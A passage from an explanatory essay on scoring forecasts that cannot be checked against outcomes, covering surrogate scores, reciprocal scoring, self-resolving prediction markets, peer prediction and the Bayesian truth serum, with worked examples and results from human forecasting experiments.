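Suppose 30% of events happen and the error rates are again 0.2 and 0.1. One peer then says "yes" 31% of the time, two peers agree on "yes" 19.9% of the time, and three do so 15.4% of the time. If the answers were unrelated to the events, two peers would agree on "yes" only 9.6% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). They agree more often than that because both are responding to the same events, and better-informed peers produce more of this extra agreement. But the same amount of extra agreement could come from accurate peers and rare events or from less accurate peers and common ones. The three-peer frequency distinguishes these cases by providing a third equation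 for the three unknowns, p, e₊ and e₋. Liu and colleagues solve these equations exactly and prove that a fourth peer would add no information.

But the equations always have two solutions. In the example, one solution has 30% of events happening and error rates of 0.2 and 0.1. The other has 70% of events happening and error rates of 0.9 and 0.8, which would mean the forecasters know a lot but report the opposite of what they believe. Both solutions fit the reports exactly as well, so collecting more reports can't show which is right. Choosing the wrong one would give the best forecasters the worst grades. The forecast of 0.8, for example, would average 0.64 when the event happened and 0.04 when it didn't.

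To resolve the ambiguity, the evaluator only needs to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common outcome, not its exact share. For example, someone grading forecasts of whether studies will replicate only has to know whether most of them do. If the outcomes are evenly split, the evaluator can't tell the two solutions apart this way, but Liu and Chen suggest adding some questions with known answers so that one outcome becomes more common.

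For catastrophes, the extra fact is easy to supply because most possible catastrophes don't happen in any given period, but the estimation is much harder. If only 1% of events happen and the error rates stay at 0.2 and 0.1, the extra agreement between two peers falls from 10.3 percentage points to about 0.5. With 1,000 questions, chance would typically move that figure by about 0.35 points, so an evaluator could easily mistake well-informed peers for uninformed ones, or the reverse.

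Honest reporting is also each forecaster's best strategy, even if the others are dishonest. This requires that the assumptions hold, that there are enough questions and forecasters, and that everyone treats all the questions the same way.

### Tests on 14 sets of human forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were known. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The other seven came from researchers at MIT, who asked about state capitals, the prices of artworks and other trivia. The majority answer was right on 58% of questions in the hardest set and 96% in the easiest.

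The researchers computed each person's surrogate score without using the outcomes and compared it with the person's real score. If the method worked perfectly, the slope between the two would be 1. The slopes were 0.74 for the Brier score, 0.73 for the log score and 0.84 for a score based on how well people ranked the events. Forecasters therefore looked more accurate than they were, and the researchers estimated that the surrogate scores understated their errors by about 20%. Multiplying every score by 1.25 would roughly correct this without changing anyone's rank. The slopes come from group averages, which hide how far individual forecasters were from the line.

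Individuals' surrogate scores correlated with their real scores at above 0.8 on nine of the 14 sets for all three scoring rules. Identifying the best forecasters was harder. Only 40% of those in the top 10% by surrogate score were also in the top 10% by Brier score, though that is four times what random selection would achieve.

These results used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when the answer was sometimes nearly obvious. Using first forecasts instead lowered the correlations only slightly. Keeping only four or five forecasts per question lowered them more. Surrogate scores still had correlations above 0.5 on more than half of the sets, but under the Brier and log rules, scores against the extremized mean reached 0.8 on more sets than surrogate scores did. An evaluator with a small panel may therefore do better with a simple reference than with a correction estimated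 from so little data.

Wang and colleagues also used surrogate scores to choose which forecasters to average. Over their 14 sets, the chosen forecasters' averaged forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.145 for the whole crowd. Four other ways of scoring people against their peers did about equally well, with means from 0.111 to 0.115. So using an unbiased estimate of accuracy made little difference when choosing good forecasters. It matters more when the evaluator wants to know how large a model's errors are, or whether one model is better than another by enough to justify its cost.

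The statistical model that Wang and colleagues used as their reference for proxy scores gave much less consistent forecasts. Its Brier score rounded to zero on one MIT set but was 0.42 on another. On that second set, averaging the forecasts of the people with the best surrogate scores gave 0.24. Wang and colleagues think the difference depends on how well the data fit the model's assumptions.

### When forecasters read the same news

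The three-peer method assumes that the questions are similar enough for each person to be equally reliable on all of them. This is plausible for studies from the same journal and year, but much less so for a list that mixes elections, pandemics and new technologies, because someone's error rate on elections is weak evidence of their error rate on pandemics.

It also assumes that the peers' errors are independent given the outcome. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee honest reports without outcomes if forecasters share other information they could use to coordinate their answers. Even without deliberate coordination, the grades can go wrong if all the forecasters have read the same misleading news report.

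Suppose, as before, that 30% of events happen and that each peer has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1. On some questions, every peer repeats the same news report, which has the same error rates. On the rest, the peers judge independently. The table compares a typical peer, whose true Brier score is 0.13, with a perfect forecaster who ignores the report and has a true score of 0. Both answer only 0% or 100%.

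| Share of questions on which everyone repeats the report | Estimated e₊ | Estimated e₋ | Typical peer's surrogate score | Perfect forecaster's surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.146 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.130 |

The peers make the same number of mistakes in every row. But when they repeat the same report, they agree more often, and this extra agreement counts as accuracy in the equations. If everyone always repeats the report, the estimated error rates are zero, the correction disappears, and the typical peer and the perfect forecaster swap scores.

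With 20% shared answers, the perfect forecaster still wins, but the gap between the two falls from 0.13 to about 0.06. The typical peer's errors also look about a quarter smaller than they are. Shared information may partly explain why the real forecasters' errors were underestimated by about 20%, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. The strong correlations they found suggest that shared mistakes were not common enough to ruin the rankings on most of the 14 sets. Language models trained on much of the same text may share more of their mistakes than those people did.

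The evaluator can compare the error rates estimated from three peers with the rates measured on questions with known outcomes. If the estimated rates are clearly lower, the forecasters probably share mistakes, and the evaluator should use the measured rates instead. But the measured rates may not apply to questions that never resolve. Many people study the polls before an election and can draw different conclusions from them, whereas forecasts of human extinction may all rely on the same few surveys and expert opinions, and nobody can measure how often those are wrong.

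## Expert panels and forecasts of other forecasts

An evaluator who wants to correct a reference's errors has to know something about them, which is hard when questions never resolve. Another approach is to improve the reference itself by giving the experts who produce it a reason to work hard and report honestly. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group. Self-resolving prediction markets reward them for predicting the forecast of a later, better-informed participant.

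### How reciprocal scoring works

In the procedure that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, an organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Both teams get the same questions. Teammates can share evidence and argue, but each person submits their own forecast. The organizer then pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. A few extreme answers can't move a median far. The organizer can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for outcomes.

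This is a form of output agreement, which means rewarding people when their answers are similar, as in the picture-labeling game described earlier. But people can agree without knowing anything. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise.

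If all three answer 500 million, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true if all three answer 100 million, or zero. Agreement on zero is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone ignores what they know or could find out and still has no reason to change. The organizer doesn't know that 500 million is the best estimate, so can't recognize this equilibrium from the answers.

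The argument for reciprocal scoring depends on three assumptions. First, the forecasters are skilled, so each expects the others to be able to find a good answer. Second, at least one of them, Anna, always does the hard work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does. Third, everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. Under these assumptions, Anna will say 500 million whatever the others say, so zero and 100 million can never win, and Bob and Charlie should do the modeling too if the prize is worth the effort.

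Bob's incentive to do the modeling depends heavily on the assumption that careful people agree. Suppose the prize is $100, the modeling costs each person $30 worth of time, and the others do the work. If careful forecasters always reach the same answer, Bob gains $70 by working too. If they agree only a quarter of the time, he can expect to lose $5.

One hard worker is enough only because everyone has to match to win the prize. In the two-team version, the target is the other team's median. If seven of the 12 people on that team report 100 million after a quick search, the median is 100 million no matter what the other five report. Forecasters therefore have to believe that most of the other team is working hard, a much stronger assumption than the one about Anna.

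Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If f is the forecast, θ the true value and f̄ the average of the other forecasts, each person tries to minimize

a(f − θ)² + b(f − f̄)² + the cost of effort,

where a is how much they value the truth and b is the size of the prize. Honest reporting is the best strategy in this model, and a larger prize leads to more effort and more accurate forecasts. However, the model assumes that forecasters have no starting estimate in common, so each relies entirely on their own research and expects the others' forecasts to center on the same value.

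The result changes if the forecasters share a starting estimate. Suppose everyone has read a published figure of 100 million, and one forecaster's own research suggests 500 million. If the forecaster trusts both equally, their honest estimate is 300 million. They expect the other forecasters' research to average 300 million as well, but those forecasters will also give half the weight to the published figure and report about 200 million. A forecaster who values the truth and the prize equally should then report 250 million. If everyone adjusts for the others doing the same, the forecaster's report falls to about 233 million, and if everyone cares only about the prize, it falls to 100 million. This is the strategic shading described earlier, and many long-run questions have a well-known published figure that forecasters can shade toward.

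### Four objections and the replies to them

Karger and colleagues consider four reasons why forecasters might not report what they believe, one of which is that they expect the other team to be biased. Recruiting people with records of accuracy is meant to address this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues warn that the method fails if participants take the shortcut of caricaturing the other team, for example as hawks obsessed with biological war, and copying the answer they imagine such people would give.

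Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team hasn't seen. The proposed remedy is again to use large teams that share information freely, but this works less well for obscure evidence.

Laziness is harder to prevent. The organizer can recruit people who value their reputations, require everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussions, and hold a competition within each team for the best written explanation, with outside judges grading creativity, logic and factual accuracy. These measures could well increase effort, but if a forecast is for 2100, the judges can check only the facts in its explanation, not the forecast itself.

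The last objection is that two friends on opposite teams could collude by agreeing on a number in advance and skipping the analysis. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and using more than two teams. The organizer could also score each person against randomly chosen members of other teams, so that a private agreement with one friend would rarely help. These measures address deliberate cheating, but forecasters can also settle on a familiar published number without speaking to each other.

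### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants gave a best estimate and a range for each quantity.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts came to the outcomes, a method the researchers called Brier scoring. A second competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy did not affect their chances of winning. The table shows each group's median error, rescaled so that the control group's average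 is zero. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group's best estimates were significantly better than the control group's (p = 0.001) and about as good as the Brier group's (p = 0.40). The typical participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring and 37 in the control group. So people made an effort when the prize depended on a panel instead of the outcome.

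The near-tie in the medians doesn't establish that the two methods work equally well. On average, the Brier group beat the controls by 0.18 and the reciprocal group beat them by 0.12, which would mean reciprocal scoring delivered two-thirds of the benefit. Both the gap in the averages and the near-tie in the medians could be due to chance.

The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on full ranges (p = 0.03), but this measure favors narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in the forecaster's range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Forecasters therefore get the best expected total by giving the same number for all five points, however uncertain they are. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so its advantage may come partly from narrower ranges rather than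 better knowledge.

A larger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast fairly well when they try to match an accurate panel that has its own incentive to be right. It did not test two groups who are each paid only for matching the other, where everyone might settle on an answer that takes little effort.

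The participants also seem to have had little idea how the panel's forecasts would differ from their own. For daily COVID-19 cases in India, the typical participant forecast was about 122,000 under reciprocal scoring and 118,000 under Brier scoring, while the panel's was about 75,000. Someone who can't guess how a panel will differ can do little except forecast the event itself. On a question like extinction risk, where earlier panels have published their answers, a participant could look up those answers instead.

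The panel also had two advantages on short-run questions that it would lack on a question about the next century. The researchers gave everyone a link to past data for each question, and the superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved. In their report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues therefore call such measures "silver-standard" and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict outcomes. They propose attaching a reciprocal question to every long-run question that will eventually resolve. Researchers could then learn whether grades based on reciprocal questions and grades based on outcomes differ more as the wait gets longer, although the answer for the longest waits would come too late to help.

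### Ranking COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that could not be resolved. Two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two-week exercise, then shared their reasoning with their own team.

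Subtracting each policy forecast from the baseline gave the estimated number of lives the policy would save. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. The stay-at-home order ranked highest among the single policies, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked lowest.

The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the teams could read the same epidemiological models and the organizers were paying them to agree. The teams agreed less about more optimistic scenarios (a correlation of 0.60) and more pessimistic ones (0.74).

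The baseline forecasts eventually resolved, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths and the forecasters saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, because an error in the baseline may affect every policy forecast in the same way. But the estimates of lives saved are less trustworthy, because a policy can prevent more deaths in a worse epidemic.

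Even the ranking depends somewhat on how lives saved are calculated. The median forecaster thought the vaccine prize would save nobody in 2020, but subtracting the group's median forecast with the prize from its median baseline gives 15,000 lives saved, which moves the prize ahead of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people.

Karger and colleagues checked the ranking against later studies of real policies. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked the ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. Other studies found weak evidence that contact tracing worked, and the forecasters had ranked it low too. However, several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mismatch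 may be because the order they described was stricter than most that American states adopted.

*Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the paper, made its own comparison with a well-known study by Brauner and colleagues and judged the order of the policies roughly right. It added that a perfect match wouldn't have been very impressive, because a sensible forecaster would find the best available study and report its results. Such a report would still be useful to a government needing a summary of the evidence. But the agreement would then reflect the quality of the study, and forecasters would have nothing comparable to report on questions that nobody has studied well.

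After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports typically differed from their beliefs by about 15%. Some gave different answers because they thought the other team would be biased or lack information they had, and others used their own team's median to predict the other team's even if it was wrong. Such differences were therefore fairly common but small in this group, which was chosen for its accuracy and had little reason to expect the other team to lean a particular way on the topic.

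### How the choice of panel decides the grade

Forecasters disagree much more about the risk from AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament described in the first section, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and had an incentive to persuade each other. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debates barely brought the two groups closer.

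Switching the reference from one median to the other can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model puts the risk at 0.5% and another puts it at 2.5%. The table shows each model's expected extra log score penalty if the panel is right.

| Model's forecast | Superforecasters as reference (0.38%) | Experts as reference (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.0291 |
| 2.5% | 0.0143 | 0.0005 |

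The 0.5% forecast scores better against any reference below about 1.25%, and the higher forecast scores better against any reference above that. If the evaluator combines the two panels, the choice of average determines which model scores better. The ordinary average of the panels' medians is 1.69%, which favors the higher forecast. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product), often used for very small probabilities, is 1.07%, which favors the lower one.

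The disagreement also weakens the case for reciprocal scoring on this question. The method assumes that people who work hard reach the same answer, but after months of work these groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. It also works best when nobody can guess which way the other team leans. Karger and colleagues write that superforecasters' political leanings are supposed to be unknowable, or at least very hard to infer. But superforecasters' views on AI extinction are now public, so an expert who believes the risk is 3% and is scored against them has an incentive to report something close to 0.38%.

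As an alternative for topics with well-known schools of thought, Karger and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal about China policy, in which Scoblic and colleagues argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each of four schools would say. An evaluator could avoid choosing between the expert and superforecaster medians by asking a model to predict each one. But a model could do this perfectly by memorizing the published results, and its score would give no information about its own estimate of the risk.

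Another way to choose between panels is to compare their track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as progress in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

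Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to the Longterm Wiki, the experts gave the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. This is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will advance. The evidence is not conclusive, because the averages leave out the probability each group gave to progress that didn't occur, and advances on several AI tests in the same few years are closely related events. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can foresee powerful AI and still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, as discussed in the first section.

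The choice of panel matters less when the panels agree. If the median expert and the median superforecaster predicted dates for an AI milestone that were only a few years apart, switching panels would rarely change a model's grade. But both panels could be wrong by decades in the same direction.

### Markets that pay out on a later forecast

A self-resolving prediction market uses its own last forecast as the reference, so it needs no separate panel. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds what they know and reports a probability. After every report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on the last forecast.

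Each report gets the log-score penalty described earlier, also called the cross-entropy, with the last forecast as the reference. The forecaster earns the previous report's penalty minus their own, which measures how much they improved on the market. Suppose the market stands at 50%, a forecaster moves it to 60% and the last forecast turns out to be 70%. The penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.632, and the forecaster earns 0.061. Moving the market all the way to 70% would have earned 0.082. If the last forecast had been 40%, the forecaster would have lost 0.061 by moving the market to 60%.

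The design relies on the last forecaster knowing more than earlier ones. Someone who reports honestly can expect later forecasters to take that report into account and add their own evidence. The new evidence could move the forecast, but someone who believes 60% can't expect it to move the forecast up or down on average, or they would already believe a different number. So they expect the last forecast to average 60%, and reporting 60% gives them the best expected payment.

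However, because later forecasters see earlier reports, a forecaster could try to mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% in which one person's evidence will move their belief to either 49% or 99%, and the next forecaster knows almost nothing. If the person believes 49%, an honest report gets a penalty of about 0.693. If they report 99% instead, the next forecaster believes them and also reports about 99%, and the penalty falls to about 0.055 because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

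Hiding the report from the next forecaster would remove this temptation but bring back the incentive to shade toward what everyone already believes. Srinivasan and colleagues instead require enough independent forecasters between the report and the last forecast that the evidence they add outweighs a lie. They prove a limit on the gap between what a forecaster believes and what that forecaster expects the last forecast to be. The limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional forecaster. If each person's private evidence points to the correct answer a given share of the time, their formula can be used to calculate how many later forecasters guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point.

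| How often each person's evidence points the right way | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 55% | 461 |

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, so fewer people may often be enough. But the numbers grow quickly as the evidence gets weaker, and evidence about the distant future is usually weak. Random stopping also makes the market expensive. If 45 later forecasters are needed and the market has a 1 in 65 chance of ending after each report, it will have 65 participants on average. Each of them has about an even chance of being too close to the end and receiving the flat fee regardless of their answer.

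An organizer who knows how much forecasters' possible pieces of evidence differ can choose how many later forecasters to use so that each forecaster does strictly best by reporting honestly when the others do. This is called a truthful equilibrium. If the organizer doesn't know how much the evidence differs, Srinivasan and colleagues guarantee only an approximate version, in which a forecaster might gain by lying, but by no more than a small amount the organizer chose in advance.

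The market still has uninformative equilibria, but they are unattractive. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report, so everyone except the first forecaster earns nothing. Anna, Bob and Charlie, by contrast, could win the full prize by all saying zero. Forecasters in the market could still do as well as they would by reporting honestly if they all reversed their answers, reporting 20% when they believe 80%, although Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

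The theory assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. If everyone has read the same few surveys about AI risk, a hundred later forecasters add little new evidence, and a misleading early report could remain uncorrected. Srinivasan and colleagues also leave open what happens when research takes effort. A forecaster who expects to earn too little from the market to justify that effort may prefer to repeat the current number and earn nothing.

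Astral Codex Ten describes a related proposal from a reader for questions that resolve very late, such as whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders today would bet on a market's forecast five years from now, traders in that market would bet on the next market's forecast, and only the last market would depend on the outcome. Every earlier market would rely on a later and probably better-informed forecast. For a question about human extinction, though, traders in the last market could collect only if humanity survived.

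### Experiments and manipulation

Experiments so far have tested simpler markets that pay out on the closing price. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) argue that traders in such a market will bet on the question as written, because it is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice. They point out that stock prices also depend on what other traders will pay, yet people still study how well companies are doing. But shares also pay dividends, which tie their prices to something outside the market.

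In a test of the idea, six people estimated the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn. In each of ten rounds, three of them traded in an ordinary market that paid according to the urn's true contents, and the other three traded in a market that paid according to its own closing price. The traders saw five random draws, one per minute. Each market closed at a random time, which made it risky to wait and place a large bet at the end.

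The closing prices of the two markets differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving markets had the smaller average squared error, 0.012 compared with 0.033, but this was mainly due to one round in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true figure was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a difference between the two kinds of market. In interviews afterward, only four of the six participants clearly understood how the payments differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged people to answer the question as written.

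*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) later supported the same conclusion. It found that prices in an ordinary market and its matching self-resolving market moved together more closely than prices in randomly paired markets, and that the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy. These early results are encouraging for questions where traders receive fresh evidence and have no stake in the answer. When the question is about the balls in an urn, traders have no published expert estimate to copy, and nobody gains from misleading the public about the answer.

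Someone might well want to influence a market on AI risk. If a trader pushes the price too high in an ordinary market, others can profit by correcting it, because payments depend on the outcome. If payments depend on the closing price instead, a trader who corrects the error can lose money when the manipulator keeps pushing the price up. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suspect that even slight signs of manipulation could make traders stop betting on the question itself, but they did not test this.

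Random stopping limits the damage but does not remove it. If five of 50 forecasters want to push the answer upward and arrive in random order, there is a 10% chance that one of them makes the last forecast. Even an honest last forecaster will have read the earlier reports and may have believed them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts so that no single person sets the reference. They also suggest having the organizer place trusted forecasters at the end of the market. By the worst-case figures above, that could require 45 trusted people whose evidence is right 70% of the time, and the organizer would again have to decide whose judgment to trust.

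## Peer prediction and why agreement alone is not enough

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for coming close to other people's forecasts, so someone with unusual evidence may do better by hiding it. In peer prediction, the organizer instead uses one person's answer to calculate how likely a peer is to give each possible answer, then scores that person on how well those probabilities predict the peer's actual answer. An unusual answer can earn a good score even if the peer disagrees, as long as it improves the prediction.

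### How an answer becomes a prediction

Witkowski (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction*, illustrates the difference with hotel guests. In the example, 30% of hotels are good, and guests have a good stay 60% of the time at a good hotel and 10% of the time at a bad one. Someone who has just had a good stay should think the next guest has a 46% chance of having one too. After a bad stay, they should think the chance is 18%.

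If the organizer pays $2 whenever two guests' reports match, a guest who had a good stay expects $0.92 for saying so and $1.08 for calling the stay bad. The good stay is evidence that the hotel is good, but the other guest is still more likely to have had a bad stay. Paying for agreement therefore suppresses minority opinions.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; final version 2005) proposed the alternative and named it peer prediction. The organizer predicts a 46% chance that the next guest will report a good stay if the current guest reports a good one, and an 18% chance if the current guest reports a bad one. The current guest's payment is the logarithm of the probability this prediction gave to the next guest's actual report. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The payments are all negative, but the organizer can add a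 fixed fee without changing anyone's incentives.

A guest who had a good stay now expects a score of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.90 for a false one. Because the log score is proper, the guest does best when the organizer's prediction matches the guest's own belief, and an honest report produces that match. The guest never has to state a probability. But this assumes the next guest will also be honest, so honesty is an equilibrium but not always the best choice.

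The organizer must also know how common good hotels are and how often each kind provides a good stay, and the guests must believe the same figures. Suppose the guests think only 5% of hotels are good, while the organizer still assumes 30%. A guest who had a good stay then thinks the next guest has a 22% chance of one. That is closer to the 18% the organizer would predict after a bad report than to the 46% after a good one, so the guest expects a better score from calling the stay bad (−0.53 instead of −0.65). Miller and colleagues consider estimating these figures from past reviews, which is reasonable for hotels but not for events that have never happened.

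The organizer can also use the method when people report one after another, by scoring each person against the next. But the last person would have no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest, which would remove the previous person's reason too, and so on back to the start. To prevent this, the organizer can score the last few people against each other in a ring and keep their reports secret until all of them have answered.

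### When saying the same thing pays more than honesty

Suppose two people each privately flip the coin from earlier sections, which lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Someone who sees heads thinks there is a 68% chance that the other person also saw heads, so a report of heads is treated as a prediction of 68% heads, and a report of tails as a prediction of 32%. The table shows what someone who saw heads can expect to earn.

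| What the other person does | Payment for reporting heads | Payment for reporting tails |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.63 | −0.90 |
| Always says heads | −0.39 | −1.14 |

If the other person is honest, you score highest by being honest too. But if both people always say heads, each scores −0.39, which is better than the −0.63 each would score if both were honest. Neither can improve their score by changing alone, so always saying heads is an uninformative equilibrium.

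Larger payments don't solve the problem. Miller and colleagues show that an organizer can make effort worthwhile by multiplying all the payments by a constant. Someone who doesn't flip the coin expects −0.76 points, and flipping it adds about 0.14. If a flip takes $1 of effort, the organizer has to pay at least $7.40 per point. At that rate, two people who both say heads without flipping earn about $1.80 more each than two honest people, and they also save the $1 of effort.

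### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

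log (actual share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the group predicted. The organizer also scores the predictions, so people have a reason to make them carefully.

Suppose each person in a large group flips the same coin once and is asked what they saw. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. People who see heads predict that 68% of the group will say heads, and people who see tails predict 32%. An answer's score is the natural log of the ratio of the share of people who gave it to the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. With the 80% coin, 80% of people say heads but the mean prediction is about 58%, so saying heads scores 0.31 and saying tails scores −0.62. With the 20% coin, these scores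 are reversed. Someone who sees heads is 80% confident that they have the 80% coin, so they expect to score 0.13 for saying heads and −0.43 for saying tails.

This works because people treat their own answer as evidence about everyone else's. Weaver and Prelec cite an experiment in which students who were willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus gave higher estimates of how many others would do so than students who refused. The method can work for minority opinions too. Someone who knows that Chicago is not the capital of Illinois may expect most people to get this wrong, but will still expect the correct answer to be more common than the people who get it wrong expect.

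The truth serum still assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them in the same way, which implies that people who give the same answer also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that, in practice, predictions vary considerably among people who give the same answer. The original method also needs a large group, although Lehmann describes later versions for as few as two or three people.

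The truth serum does not remove uninformative equilibria either. If the organizer weights answer and prediction scores equally, the group's average total is always zero. A group that agrees to say heads, and predicts that everyone will, therefore scores the same on average as an honest group. This improves on the original mechanism, where coordination scored higher than honesty, but it still gives people no reason to spend effort on finding the answer.

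### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Multi-task mechanisms pay people more for honest answers than for giving the same answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced one for yes-or-no questions in 2013, and Shnayder and others later extended it to questions with more than two options. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes the payment as 1 if two people agree on a question and 0 if they don't, minus the agreement expected by chance. The organizer estimates chance agreement from how often each person gives each answer on other questions.

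Suppose two people report on many such coins. If both are honest, they agree 68% of the time. Each says heads half the time, so they would agree on 50% of the coins by chance, and the average payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say heads, they agree 100% of the time, but their chance rate of agreement is also 100%, so the average payment is zero.

The organizer no longer has to know the probabilities or ask for predictions about the group. Instead, each person has to answer several similar questions and treat them all the same way, as in the three-peer method for estimating error rates. The coins count as similar because each is equally likely to be either kind.

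Mutual-information mechanisms extend this idea by measuring everything that one person's answers reveal about another's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, define several measures, the simplest of which is

Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

Here P(x, y) is the share of questions on which one person answers x and the other answers y. P(x)P(y) is the share expected if their answers were unrelated, and the sum covers every pair of answers. For two honest people and many coins, each matching pair has a share of 34% and each mismatched pair 16%. Unrelated answers would give each pair 25%, so the four differences of 0.09 add up to 0.36. The total falls to 0.18 if one person ignores the flip half the time and answers at random, and to zero if that person always says heads.

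The data processing inequality guarantees that people can't increase this measure by distorting what they saw. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any other strategy even when others are dishonest, whereas the original mechanism needs the others to be honest. This guarantee still requires similar questions that everyone treats in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that the original guarantee also needs an infinite number of questions. According to Lehmann, a later version needs about 20 questions per person if each question has ten possible answers.

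Both kinds of payment stay the same if everyone swaps heads and tails, so the organizer has to assume that people don't do this. The payments also measure how closely answers are related, whereas surrogate scores estimate how accurate a forecast is.

Most of these methods require people to choose from a short list of answers, which makes them hard to use for probability forecasts. Lehmann considers asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on. A hundred of these questions would narrow the probability to within one percentage point, but they would exhaust the people answering them.

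### Whether people find the uninformative equilibria

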